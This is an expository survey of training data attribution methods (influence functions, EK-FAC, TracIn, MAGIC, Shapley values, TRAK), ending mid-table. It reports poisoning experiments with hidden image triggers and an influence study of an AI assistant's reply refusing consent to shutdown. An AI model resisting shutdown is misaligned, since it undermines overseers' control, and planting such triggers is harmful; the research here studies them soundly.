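*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) studies how many steps ahead an influence score can predict the result of continuing training on slightly changed data. It examines five assumptions behind influence methods and concludes that four can be repaired.

One assumption is convexity. They proved that the formula itself doesn't need it. If the Hessian is invertible at a point where the gradient is zero, slightly changing an example's weight creates a new such point nearby, and the formula gives the direction to it. A second assumption is that the Hessian is safe to invert. In their ResNet, its most negative eigenvalue (the curvature along one direction) was about −5, far too large for ordinary regularisation of around 0.0001 to cancel. They therefore use only the directions with the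 strongest curvature and hold the rest fixed.

The next two concern the path of training. The Hessian formula ignores that path, so retraining is not guaranteed to reach the nearby point. TracIn, which sums products of gradients over training checkpoints, does use the path, but it treats the steps as separate contributions. An example that changes the parameters at step 10 also changes every later gradient, and TracIn's sum omits this effect. Schioppa and colleagues derived the missing term.

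The assumption they could not repair is that a small change in the data produces a proportionally small change in the final parameters. If a change of weight $\epsilon$ alters the gradients by at most $C\epsilon$, and $S$ is the sum of the learning rates (the step sizes) so far, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

$$C\epsilon\, S\,(1 + e^{2AS}),$$

where $A$ limits how quickly the losses and gradients vary. This is only an upper bound, and a pessimistic one. But when they gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training, the parameters of both a BERT language model and a ResNet did move apart exponentially.

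To see how this affects predictions, they reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. They kept the order of the data and all other random choices fixed. For BERT, influence scores predicted the changes well for the first few steps, but the correlation then quickly fell to around zero. For ResNet, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily. Random variation between training runs therefore cannot fully explain why influence scores fail to predict the results of retraining.

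Both analyses limit influence to models close to the trained one, but they lead to different tests. Bae and colleagues use penalties to keep the model near its old parameters and predictions, while Schioppa and colleagues limit the number of further training steps. The second test is closer to what a developer might do, such as trying to correct a misclassification by training for a few steps on relabelled influential examples. Schioppa and colleagues found that this worked better than using random examples, clearly for BERT but only slightly for ResNet.

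### The Gauss-Newton matrix and EK-FAC

The PBRF also justifies a change that researchers had already made to the formula. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative curvature, and its inverse then sends the estimate in a meaningless direction. They therefore replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix,

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top H_i J_i,$$

where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. $G$ keeps the curvature of the loss and drops the curvature of the network. Take a model with one parameter $u$, output $u^2$ and target 1. At $u = 0.5$ the squared loss has a second derivative of −1, but the Gauss-Newton value is $1 \times 2 \times 1 = 2$.

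For the usual losses $G$ is never negative in any direction, so $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse. The influence score becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

Differentiating the PBRF with respect to the weight of $z$ gives exactly this matrix. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on steering a model through its internal activations, uses the same argument and describes the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF. The formula is exact for the derivative, but removing an example completely is a finite change, so linearisation error remains.

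$G$ is still far too large to store for a language model. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes it manageable by treating each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of $G$ has $10^{12}$ entries. The gradient for each weight is the product of the activation entering it and the gradient at its output. If activations and output gradients vary independently, this part of $G$ splits into two matrices of a million entries each, one for the activations and one for the output gradients.

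That independence is only an approximation. EK-FAC takes the main directions (the eigenvectors) from the two small matrices, then uses the full gradients to measure the curvature along each direction. This adds another million numbers for the layer. Damping adds $\lambda$ to each of these numbers, and inverting the matrix means dividing by the sums. The main computation happens once per model, whereas LiSSA has to run again for every query.

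### Influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC to four language models from the AI company Anthropic, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier influence work had 300 million. Computing a gradient for every training text would have taken as much computation as training the model, so they scanned only a fraction of the data, at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, and compressed the query gradients so many queries could share one scan. For some queries, they also used a variant of BM25, a text search formula, to select 10,000 candidates that shared words with the query.

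*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* checked its scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), not against retraining. On small regression and image datasets, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than a plain product of gradients. The same held for five queries on the 810-million-parameter model, where the PBRF itself had to be approximated with many optimisation steps. The paper reports no such check on the three larger models.

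Their best-known finding is that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the top sequences included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks why its crew can't stay, and a story about a man close to death in the desert. Similarly, for an arithmetic problem about selling clips, the smallest model's list included a legal text about clips on a lift cable, while the largest model's list had worked solutions to other mathematical problems. In the smallest model, English training texts had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish versions of two queries, but they had more influence in the larger models. *Under the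 Influence* (2026) reports a similar tendency for one grammatical pattern in much smaller models, each trained only once.

Influence was also spread across many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the output's probability by about 2.7, and scores above 0.1 were rare in the largest model. No single text accounts for a typical output, so a list of the ten most influential texts shows only a small part of what produced it.

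Grosse and colleagues tested the effect of word order with invented facts. In their query, the model had to complete a sentence about the first president of the Republic of Astrobia with the name Zorald Pfaff. They then scored the influence of synthetic training sentences on this completion. Sentences that gave the description before the name had high influence, even when reworded. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, and deleting the description made no further difference, so the little influence left came from the name alone. The results were similar for translation. For a query from English to Mandarin, putting the Mandarin first in the most influential training texts cut their influence by a factor of ten or more.

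Grosse and colleagues suggest that a network mainly uses its lower layers to process words it has read and its upper layers to form predictions, so learning to predict a name would not teach it what follows that name. Later training experiments found the same limitation directly, as language models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". This agreement is good evidence that influence scores can reveal real patterns in how a model generalises, but it doesn't establish that the score of any particular text is right.

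The evidence on abstraction is weaker because it consists largely of people reading the top texts and judging them relevant, which does not test the effect of removing those texts. Grosse and colleagues also set aside sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They could not tell whether such cases were errors or real influence. They checked only the smallest language model against the PBRF, but the most striking examples come from the largest. The trend with size may well be real, but these experiments cannot rule out that the method produces part of it.

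The analysis also covered only the MLP layers of each model, and only before fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The influential texts can suggest where an answer like the refusal to shut down came from, but they don't explain why the finished assistant gave it.

### Is the PBRF the right question?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity and are not inherently fragile. This is convincing as a diagnosis of the formula. It also gives researchers a stable target for improving their algorithms, whereas retraining large networks is often too noisy to provide one. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adapted the PBRF to networks that process graphs, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) devote a section to it in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding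 AI from the Inside*.

The reply is less successful as a defence of influence scores as explanations. Suppose an applicant asks whether the bank would have refused the loan if its model had been trained without a certain past customer's record. That question is about a model that never learned from the record. The PBRF instead starts with a model that did, raises its loss on the record, and penalises every other change in its predictions. If the record helped the model learn a general rule early in training, the PBRF will tend to keep the rule, because the predictions for other customers depend on it.

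The same problem affects machine unlearning, which usually aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. *IMU* (2025), an unlearning paper, still describes influence estimates in deep networks as often brittle and unreliable, though it acknowledges that others have defended them.

Agreement with the PBRF is also a limited test because the PBRF includes the same damping and closeness to the old model that the formula assumes. A high correlation shows that the software computes its intended quantity well, but it doesn't show whether that quantity describes how training shaped the model. Grosse and colleagues say they did not address that question. They expect the method to miss changes that need several parts of a network to develop together, such as the formation of a new circuit. The definition of the PBRF also includes $\lambda$, and an applicant would have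 no reason to prefer one value of it to another.

According to *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025), influence estimates remain inaccurate, however efficiently researchers compute them, unless they correct for how sharply the validation loss curves around the trained parameters. The PBRF does not settle this because it only specifies which parameters the model should move to. The linear estimate of the query's loss is a separate step.

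Many uses of influence estimates don't need an exact prediction of what retraining would do. Bae and colleagues mention finding mislabelled examples, where a developer can inspect the examples the scores flag. Developers can also use the scores to form hypotheses about which data to change. A developer who wants to know why a model gives a certain answer could use them to narrow millions of texts down to a few hundred, then retrain without those texts and see whether the answer changes. The retraining would provide the evidence about cause, so the scores would only have to pick candidates better than a method that needs less computation.

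## Random variation between training runs

If the bank trained its loan model twice on the same records, it would get two different models, because the initialisation and the order of the records are random. The refused applicant wants to know how a past customer's record affected the particular model used to decide their application, but a developer deciding whether to delete that record before training a new model needs to know its average effect across training runs.

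Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why an answer to the developer's question can't fully answer the applicant's. Let $f$ be the output of a model retrained on changed data, which varies from run to run, and let $\hat f$ be a prediction of it made without retraining. The expected squared error over training runs is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f - f)^2\right] = \underbrace{(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\right]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

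A method that predicts the average outcome exactly removes the reducible part of the prediction error. The irreducible part is the variance between runs, which no method can reduce. Suppose three runs without the customer's record give "refuse" probabilities of 0.70, 0.78 and 0.86. The best prediction is their average, 0.78, which is still off by about 0.065 in a typical run. If the average with the record is 0.80, the record's average effect is 0.02, less than a third of that error.

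### How much the scores change

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard measured this variation on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, using a small convolutional network. They changed the random initialisation, the order of the data or the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and kept everything else fixed. For each of 200 test images, they correlated the scores of all the training images between pairs of models.

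| Method | New initialisation | New data order | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.043 | 0.112 | 0.147 |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.011 |
| TracIn (checkpoints) | 0.782 | 0.849 | 0.739 |
| Representer points | 0.862 | 0.972 | 0.936 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.782 | 0.933 | 0.901 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.955 | 0.976 | 0.972 |

Representer point selection compares the activations of the network's last hidden layer for the two images and weights the result by the training image's loss gradient. Gradient cosine compares only the directions of the two loss gradients, while the dot product also depends on their lengths.

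The most influential images also changed with the initialisation. The top 10% by leave-one-out effect overlapped by only 19%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. On a second dataset, of handwritten letters A and B, the overlap was 12%.

Researchers had been using leave-one-out retraining as the gold standard for testing influence methods. It involves no approximation, yet its results from two runs correlate at only 0.043. A method whose scores are the same for every run should therefore correlate with any single run at no more than about 0.21 (the square root of 0.043), even if it gives every image's average effect perfectly. A low correlation with one retraining is thus weak evidence about whether a method estimates the average effect well.

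The choice of task probably makes things worse, because the networks classified 95 to 100% of the images correctly, and removing one of 1,000 easy digits leaves very little effect to measure. For *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained small networks ten times with all the data and ten times without each training image. They used the last five checkpoints of every run and tested whether the average change in loss differed from zero. With varying initialisations, the mean p-value (the probability of so large a difference if the image had no effect) was 0.33 for 150 digits and 0.69 for 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. When they fixed the initialisation and varied only the batches, it fell to 0.025 and 0.49, so initialisation was the larger source of noise.

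More complex models were noisier. With a fixed initialisation, the mean p-value on the digits rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.79 for a vision transformer with small trainable adapters. In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect, and they recommend using attribution only for such pairs. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because finding the pairs requires repeatedly retraining the model, which attribution methods are supposed to make unnecessary.

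### Expected scores and poisoned examples

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard concluded that an example's influence depends on the state of the model and on the other data, so it makes little sense to report a score from a single run. They proposed expected scores, which average over many models with different initialisations and data orders, and compared averages from two separate sets of 20 models. On the digits, the correlation for checkpoint-based TracIn rose from 0.81 between single models to 0.94 between averages, and for leave-one-out retraining it rose from 0.24 to 0.60. The correlation for influence functions did not improve. On the letters, the correlation for leave-one-out retraining stayed near zero. The method may still have a stable average there, because single runs correlated at only 0.004, and at that level each average would need about 250 runs before two averages correlated at 0.5.

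Stability alone is also a poor goal. A score based only on the pixels of the two images would be identical in every run but contain no information about training. Nguyen and colleagues similarly describe gradient cosine as overconfident because its mean p-value on the digits was 0.003, compared with 0.33 for the true effect.

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard therefore wanted a test in which the cause of a prediction was known. They added a small visual trigger to 100 training images of a 0 and relabelled them as 1, so that the network learned to call any image with the trigger a 1. When the network calls a new 0 with the trigger a 1, the poisoned training images should have the highest scores. They used the same procedure on the letters, and averaged scores over 20 models.

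Every method passed on the digits, but only gradient cosine and two versions of TracIn passed on the letters. According to the paper, the three most stable methods (representer points, gradient dot product and gradient cosine) were also the worst at this task. Its results support this for representer points and the dot product, but not for gradient cosine, the most stable method. The influence function, one of the least stable methods, also failed on the letters, so stability was not a good guide to success.

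The test has a ground truth, unlike the class-based checks that the two researchers reject. But it is easy in one respect: 100 examples share an artificial feature that determines the answer, and a method only has to score them higher than clean images on average. It doesn't test whether a method can measure the effect of one ordinary example.

### Following the training run

An influence function uses only the final parameters. TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, gives each example credit for what happened to the query's loss when training used that example. If each step uses one example, the ideal score is

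$$\sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \left[L(q,\theta_t) - L(q,\theta_{t+1})\right],$$

where $z_t$ is the example used at step $t$. The scores of all examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss during training.

These scores depend on the order of the training examples. In a small example, the model predicts a constant, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training value in turn. The training values are 2 and 6, the query's true value is 5, and the loss is the squared error. If the 2 comes first, the prediction moves to 1 and then to 3.5. The query's loss falls from 25 to 16 and then to 2.25, so the 2 gets a score of 9 and the 6 gets 13.75. If the 6 comes first, the prediction moves to 3 and then back to 2.5. The loss falls to 4 and then rises to 6.25, so the 6 gets 21 and the 2 gets −2.25.

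The scores also differ from leave-one-out effects. Training on the 6 alone gives a prediction of 3 and a loss of 4, so when the 2 comes first, removing it raises the loss by only 1.75. TracIn gives the 2 a score of 9 because the score doesn't account for how the 2 changes the next step. Without the 2, the 6 would have moved the prediction further.

The ideal score requires knowing the query during training. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this by approximating each change in loss with gradients and using only saved checkpoints:

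$$\sum_{i} \eta_i\, \nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i}),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate before checkpoint $i$. On MNIST, the gradient approximation correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step. Using checkpoints also removes the dependence on when an example happened to appear, which helps explain why this version was much steadier than the ideal one when Karthikeyan K and Søgaard changed the data order (0.85 against 0.35).

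Pruthi and colleagues repeated Koh and Liang's search for wrong labels, this time on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images mislabelled. They applied each method to the network's last layer. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points. TracIn found more mislabelled deer and frogs with early checkpoints and more mislabelled trucks with later ones, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. Scores computed only from the final parameters would miss this difference. Like the spam test, this one doesn't compare the scores with the result of retraining.

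### Unrolled differentiation and SOURCE

Unrolled differentiation accounts for the effect on later steps. It treats the whole training run as one long formula and differentiates the final parameters with respect to an example's weight. Let $r_t$ be the estimated change in the parameters at step $t$ if example $z$ were missing. Differentiating the update rule of gradient descent gives

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

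where $b$ is the batch size, $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss, and the last term appears only when the batch contains $z$. In the tiny model, with the 2 first, removing it changes the prediction by −1 after one step. The next step halves the difference to −0.5, which correctly turns 3.5 into 3.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, list the advantages of unrolled differentiation. It doesn't require training to have converged, it can include the optimiser and the learning rate schedule, and it can separate stages of training such as pretraining and fine-tuning. However, it uses a lot of memory, because the usual backwards calculation needs the parameters from every training step.

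Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature keep the same distribution within each one. Consider a single direction with curvature $h$, a constant learning rate $\eta$ and a segment of $K$ steps, and let $g$ be the example's gradient. Adding up the contributions from the recurrence gives an average parameter change of

$$\frac{g}{n}\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}.$$

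For a long segment this approaches $g/(nh)$, which is the influence function. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the multiplier of $g/n$ in a direction of curvature 0.5 is 1.99, close to the influence function's 2. In a direction of curvature 0.001, the influence function's multiplier is 1,000, but after 100 steps the multiplier is only about 10. SOURCE thus uses the actual length of training to limit movement in flat directions, whereas an influence function needs an arbitrary damping constant. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that the full calculation replaces the long products of matrices with matrix exponentials and computes them with EK-FAC.

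Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and evaluated SOURCE by its linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. For each of 100 subsets, they averaged the actual outputs over 5 to 100 retrainings, so they were testing predictions of the average effect, which is what the developer asks about. SOURCE did better than earlier methods on regression, image and text classification, and language modelling, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages.

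Most methods that unroll training assume plain gradient descent, so they compute the wrong derivative for models trained with AdamW, the optimiser developers usually use for language models. AdamW carries momentum from earlier steps and rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives the correct recurrence for AdamW. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using this recurrence raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual retraining results from 0.37 to 0.73 at a learning rate of 0.0001. For Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions at the lowest learning rate tested, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67.

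The remaining error came mostly from treating the effect of removal as linear, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the corrected method's correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001, 0.51 at 0.0001 and 0.09 at 0.001. Near the end of training, the method ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three rates. This fits Schioppa and colleagues' earlier finding that predictions get worse as training continues. Deng and colleagues removed each example from only one training step, so their correlations don't measure how well the method predicts the effect of removing an example from the whole run.

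### Predicting the spread of outcomes

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat random variation between training runs as part of what they want to explain. Training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible models, and they define an example's influence as the difference its removal makes to that distribution. One can measure the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the distributions with and without the example, which is roughly how far the outcomes in one would have to move to match the other.

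Suppose the bank's model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.80 in every training run. With one record removed from the training data, half of the runs give 0.65 and the other half 0.95. The mean is still 0.80, but with a cut-off of 0.7 the applicant is now refused in only half of the runs instead of all of them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar effect in a simple regression problem, where removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence changed the average prediction only modestly but made the prediction much less certain. On MNIST, they identified training images whose removal should reduce the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

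Leave-one-out retraining has been described as "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models very slightly, so it takes many runs to detect the change. A method may therefore predict the distribution well and still correlate poorly with individual retrainings. This is a fair reply to criticism of leave-one-out retraining as the gold standard, but it is of little help to someone who can do only one or two runs.

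The same paper derives influence functions without assuming convexity. Near a local minimum, and averaged over random batches, the unrolled recurrence becomes

$$r_{t+1} \approx r_t - \eta_t\left(H r_t - \tfrac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\theta)\right).$$

The estimated parameter change $r$ becomes constant when $H r = \tfrac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\theta)$, which is the equation the influence function solves. A long enough run therefore gives the influence function at whichever minimum it reaches, plus a possible component in directions where the loss is flat. Adding the estimated change to the parameters of each of many trained models gives an approximate sample of models trained without the example.

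Instead of convexity, the proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate, that training converges to a minimum rather than a saddle point, and that $r_t$ stays bounded. The theorem therefore doesn't cover models whose training stops before convergence. The exponential separation that Schioppa and colleagues observed in BERT and a ResNet would violate the bound on $r_t$ if it continued. On a small concrete-strength regression dataset, however, the influence function's predictions did approach those of unrolled differentiation, with a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

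### Fixing the randomness

Ilyas and Engstrom instead remove the variation. They fix the initialisation, the data order and every other random choice, so a given training set always produces the same model. The irreducible error is then zero, and an example's effect on that particular model has an exact value.

MAGIC computes the derivative of the query's loss with respect to every training example's weight, through the entire run and without approximating the Hessian. It starts from the query's gradient at the final parameters and passes the derivative back through each training step, recording how the weights of the examples in that step's batch affected the loss. The REPLAY algorithm recomputes intermediate states from a few saved ones, so the whole run doesn't have to be stored. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their individual derivatives.

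Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, whereas those of EK-FAC and TRAK, another gradient-based method, were wrong by orders of magnitude.

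These results show that the derivative itself can predict the effects of retraining a neural network, so much of the earlier failure must have come from approximating it or from comparing different runs. The comparison favours MAGIC, because the older methods don't follow the particular run and so cannot predict effects specific to it. The Gemma experiment covered only fine-tuning of small added matrices (LoRA) and did not measure the influence of pretraining data.

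MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. Developers may have to modify the network or the optimiser, or train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The data from those first steps then gets no score. The predictions also become less accurate as more data is left out, with a visible decline at 20%. Each query needs its own backwards pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. This took 15 minutes for one CIFAR-10 image, but explaining 1,000 outputs would take as much compute as thousands of training runs.

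A single-run answer suits the refused applicant because it concerns the model that made the decision. But with another random seed, the same record might have had the opposite effect, as the 2 did in the tiny model. A developer who plans to train a new model should therefore average over several runs, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that accurate single-run predictions make this possible. The effect on one model cannot be recovered from an average.

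### Many queries at once

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to reduce the computation MAGIC needs for each query. The exact scores form a matrix with a row for each query and a column for each training example. Because differentiation is linear, one backwards pass can compute any weighted sum of rows as easily as a single row. The method computes a limited number of these sums and estimates every row from them, using an additional forward pass for each sum.

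MAGE and SPELL are two methods for choosing the sums. MAGE minimises the total squared error of the matrix, and SPELL aims for a high LDS averaged over queries. The table gives SPELL's LDS for 500 queries after removing 1% of the data.

| Model | 50 passes | 100 passes | 500 passes (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2-style model, fine-tuned on short stories | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

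SPELL did better than random sums and better than computing exact scores for only 50 or 100 of the queries, but with a tenth of the passes it still reached less than half of the exact method's LDS. One difficulty is that the rows differ enormously in size. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the largest quarter of the rows contained 99.2% of the matrix's total squared size. As a result, MAGE's overall relative error with 500 passes was only 0.0045, while its average error per query was still 0.45. A developer who looked only at the overall error would trust explanations that are badly wrong for many queries.

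*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) presents a method for predicting any output a model would give if it had been trained without a small set of examples, even when the query is not known in advance. Adding up the effects of individual examples ignores curvature and interactions between examples, which leaves an error that more computation cannot remove. Gunn's method therefore includes higher-order derivatives. It repeats training with small random changes to all the data weights and tracks how the parameters depend on the size of the change, up to a chosen order. A user can combine the stored results later, once the query is known.

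The guarantee holds for one fixed run, and only if the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, a condition Gunn calls stability. The preparation and storage required grow with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error roughly quadruples both. Gunn found that the stability condition held in a small set of experiments with microgpt, a miniature language model, but whether it holds for large models is still unknown.

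## Influence of groups and redundant examples

Suppose the bank's training data contain two copies of a past customer's record, and training on either copy is enough to make the model refuse the applicant. Removing one copy doesn't change the refusal, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Removing both reverses the refusal, but a leave-one-out explanation would not show this combined effect.

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard illustrate the same problem with a decision boundary between two classes, each of which includes a pair of triangles. Removing one triangle hardly moves the boundary, but removing both triangles of one colour changes it completely. This can happen even when training has a single best solution, so redundancy is a separate problem from random variation between training runs.

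It also occurs in the four-chair example. With a second copy of the small chair in the data, the least-squares prediction for a new 10 kg chair is 95.19 cm. Removing one copy raises the prediction by 0.03 cm. Removing both raises it by 4.81 cm, more than 70 times the sum of the two separate effects. The 0.03 cm is the exact leave-one-out effect, so a more accurate estimate of that effect would not close the gap.

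### The Shapley value

One remedy is to measure what an example adds to smaller datasets as well as to the full one. The Shapley value, a 1953 formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, does this for every possible subset. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data in 2019 under the name data Shapley. Let $U(S)$ be the model's output on the query after training on the subset $S$, for example the probability of "refuse". For example $i$ in a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples, the value is

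$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\right].$$

This is the average change in the output when example $i$ is added, if the examples are added one at a time in random order. With the two copies, whichever is added first changes the output from 0 to 1 and the other changes nothing, so each has a value of one half.

Only this formula satisfies all four of the following axioms. The values add up to the difference between training on all the data and training on none (efficiency). Two examples that add the same amount to every subset get the same value (symmetry), and an example that adds nothing to any subset gets zero (null player). The values for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate values (linearity). These rules are attractive for paying people who supply data because they distribute the whole amount exactly once.

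The exact calculation needs a trained model for every subset, which is more than a billion models for just 30 examples. The axioms also have a cost for explanation, which shows up when one compares the two copies with two records that cause the refusal only in combination:

| | Either record suffices | Only the pair suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
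| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |

Deleting one record reverses the refusal in the second case but not in the first, even though the Shapley values are identical. A value of one half is an average over many hypothetical datasets and need not equal the effect of any deletion. Shapley values also shrink with repetition. If any one of $m$ copies suffices, each gets $1/m$. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that repeating facts across more documents causes problems for gradient-based scores too.

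### Twenty poisoned images

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, tested influence functions on a case where they knew the cause. They poisoned 20 of about 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a small red square, so that the network would give any image with the square a label they chose. Then they scored every training image by its influence on the network's loss for 20 query images with the square. Only 2 of the 20 poisoned images were among the 190 highest-scoring images.

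To test whether better estimates would have helped, they retrained the network 39 times, each time without one image. The omitted images were the ten with the highest scores, the ten with the lowest, and the remaining poisoned ones. Many of the poisoned images had leave-one-out effects nearly as low as those of clean images, so exact retraining would not have exposed the attack either. With only one model per image, random variation between runs may have hidden some effects. But in a related experiment with 50 poisoned images, the attack still worked after up to half of the training data was discarded at random, which clearly showed redundancy.

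So even a perfect estimator of the leave-one-out effect would have misled an investigator, because the images caused the misclassification as a group and leave-one-out measures the effect of removing only one image.

Lin and colleagues instead proposed the average marginal effect, which is the average change from adding an example to random subsets of different sizes. They chose an inclusion probability of 20, 40, 60 or 80%, kept each image with that probability, trained a network on the kept images, and repeated this about 2,500 times. They estimated every image's effect with a sparse linear regression on the results. The method found 59% of the poisoned images, and 95% of the images it selected were poisoned. If the inclusion probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average marginal effect is the Shapley value.

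The range of subset sizes matters. If any one of $m$ copies suffices and each example is included with probability $p$, adding a copy has an effect only when all the other copies are absent, which happens with probability $(1-p)^{m-1}$. For ten copies, this is about 0.2% at $p = 0.5$ and 13% at $p = 0.2$. This probably explains a result on handwritten characters, where 10 of 3,578 contributors had supplied poisoned data. Lin and colleagues found 79% of these contributors when they mixed values of $p$, but only 8% when they fixed $p$ at 0.5, using the same number of models.

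### Datamodels and TRAK

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, also train on random subsets, but their aim is to predict the output for any subset. A datamodel is a function that takes only the list of which training examples were present and returns a prediction of the trained model's output on one query. The linear version is

$$g(S) = w_0 + \sum_{i\in S} w_i.$$

One method trains many models on random subsets of the training data, records each model's output on the query, and fits a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The same trained models can be used for every query, so only the regression has to be repeated.

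*Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. It used them to fit a linear model for each test image that predicts a network's output from which training images the network was trained on. The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of networks trained on new random halves. The linear models' weights also helped find influential groups of training images. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the training data) chosen for that test image was enough to make the networks misclassify it.

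A linear datamodel only partly captures the effect of the bank's two copies. If each copy is present half of the time, the best fit gives each a weight of one half and predicts outputs of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 for zero, one and two copies. The true outputs are 0, 1 and 1. The datamodel therefore correctly predicts that removing both copies lowers the output by 1, but it wrongly predicts that removing just one lowers it by 0.5, when the true output stays the same.

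Few developers can train 300,000 models, but TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) needs only a handful. It treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters near their trained values, so that each example's gradient serves as its input features. A random projection compresses the gradients. The problem then resembles logistic regression, for which the Newton step estimates the effect of leaving out an example. On CIFAR-10 and on QNLI, a language task, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels did, using 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

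### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) as a common test for comparing attribution methods. If $\tau_i$ is a method's score for training example $i$, its prediction for a random subset $S_j$ is the sum $\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i$. The LDS compares the order of these sums with the order of the outputs of models retrained on the same subsets.

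Suppose a method gives four of the bank's records, A, B, C and D, scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 for their support of a refusal. The bank retrains on four pairs of records:

| Records kept | Sum of scores | Rank | "Refuse" after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B, D | 0.3 | 3 | 0.65 | 3 |
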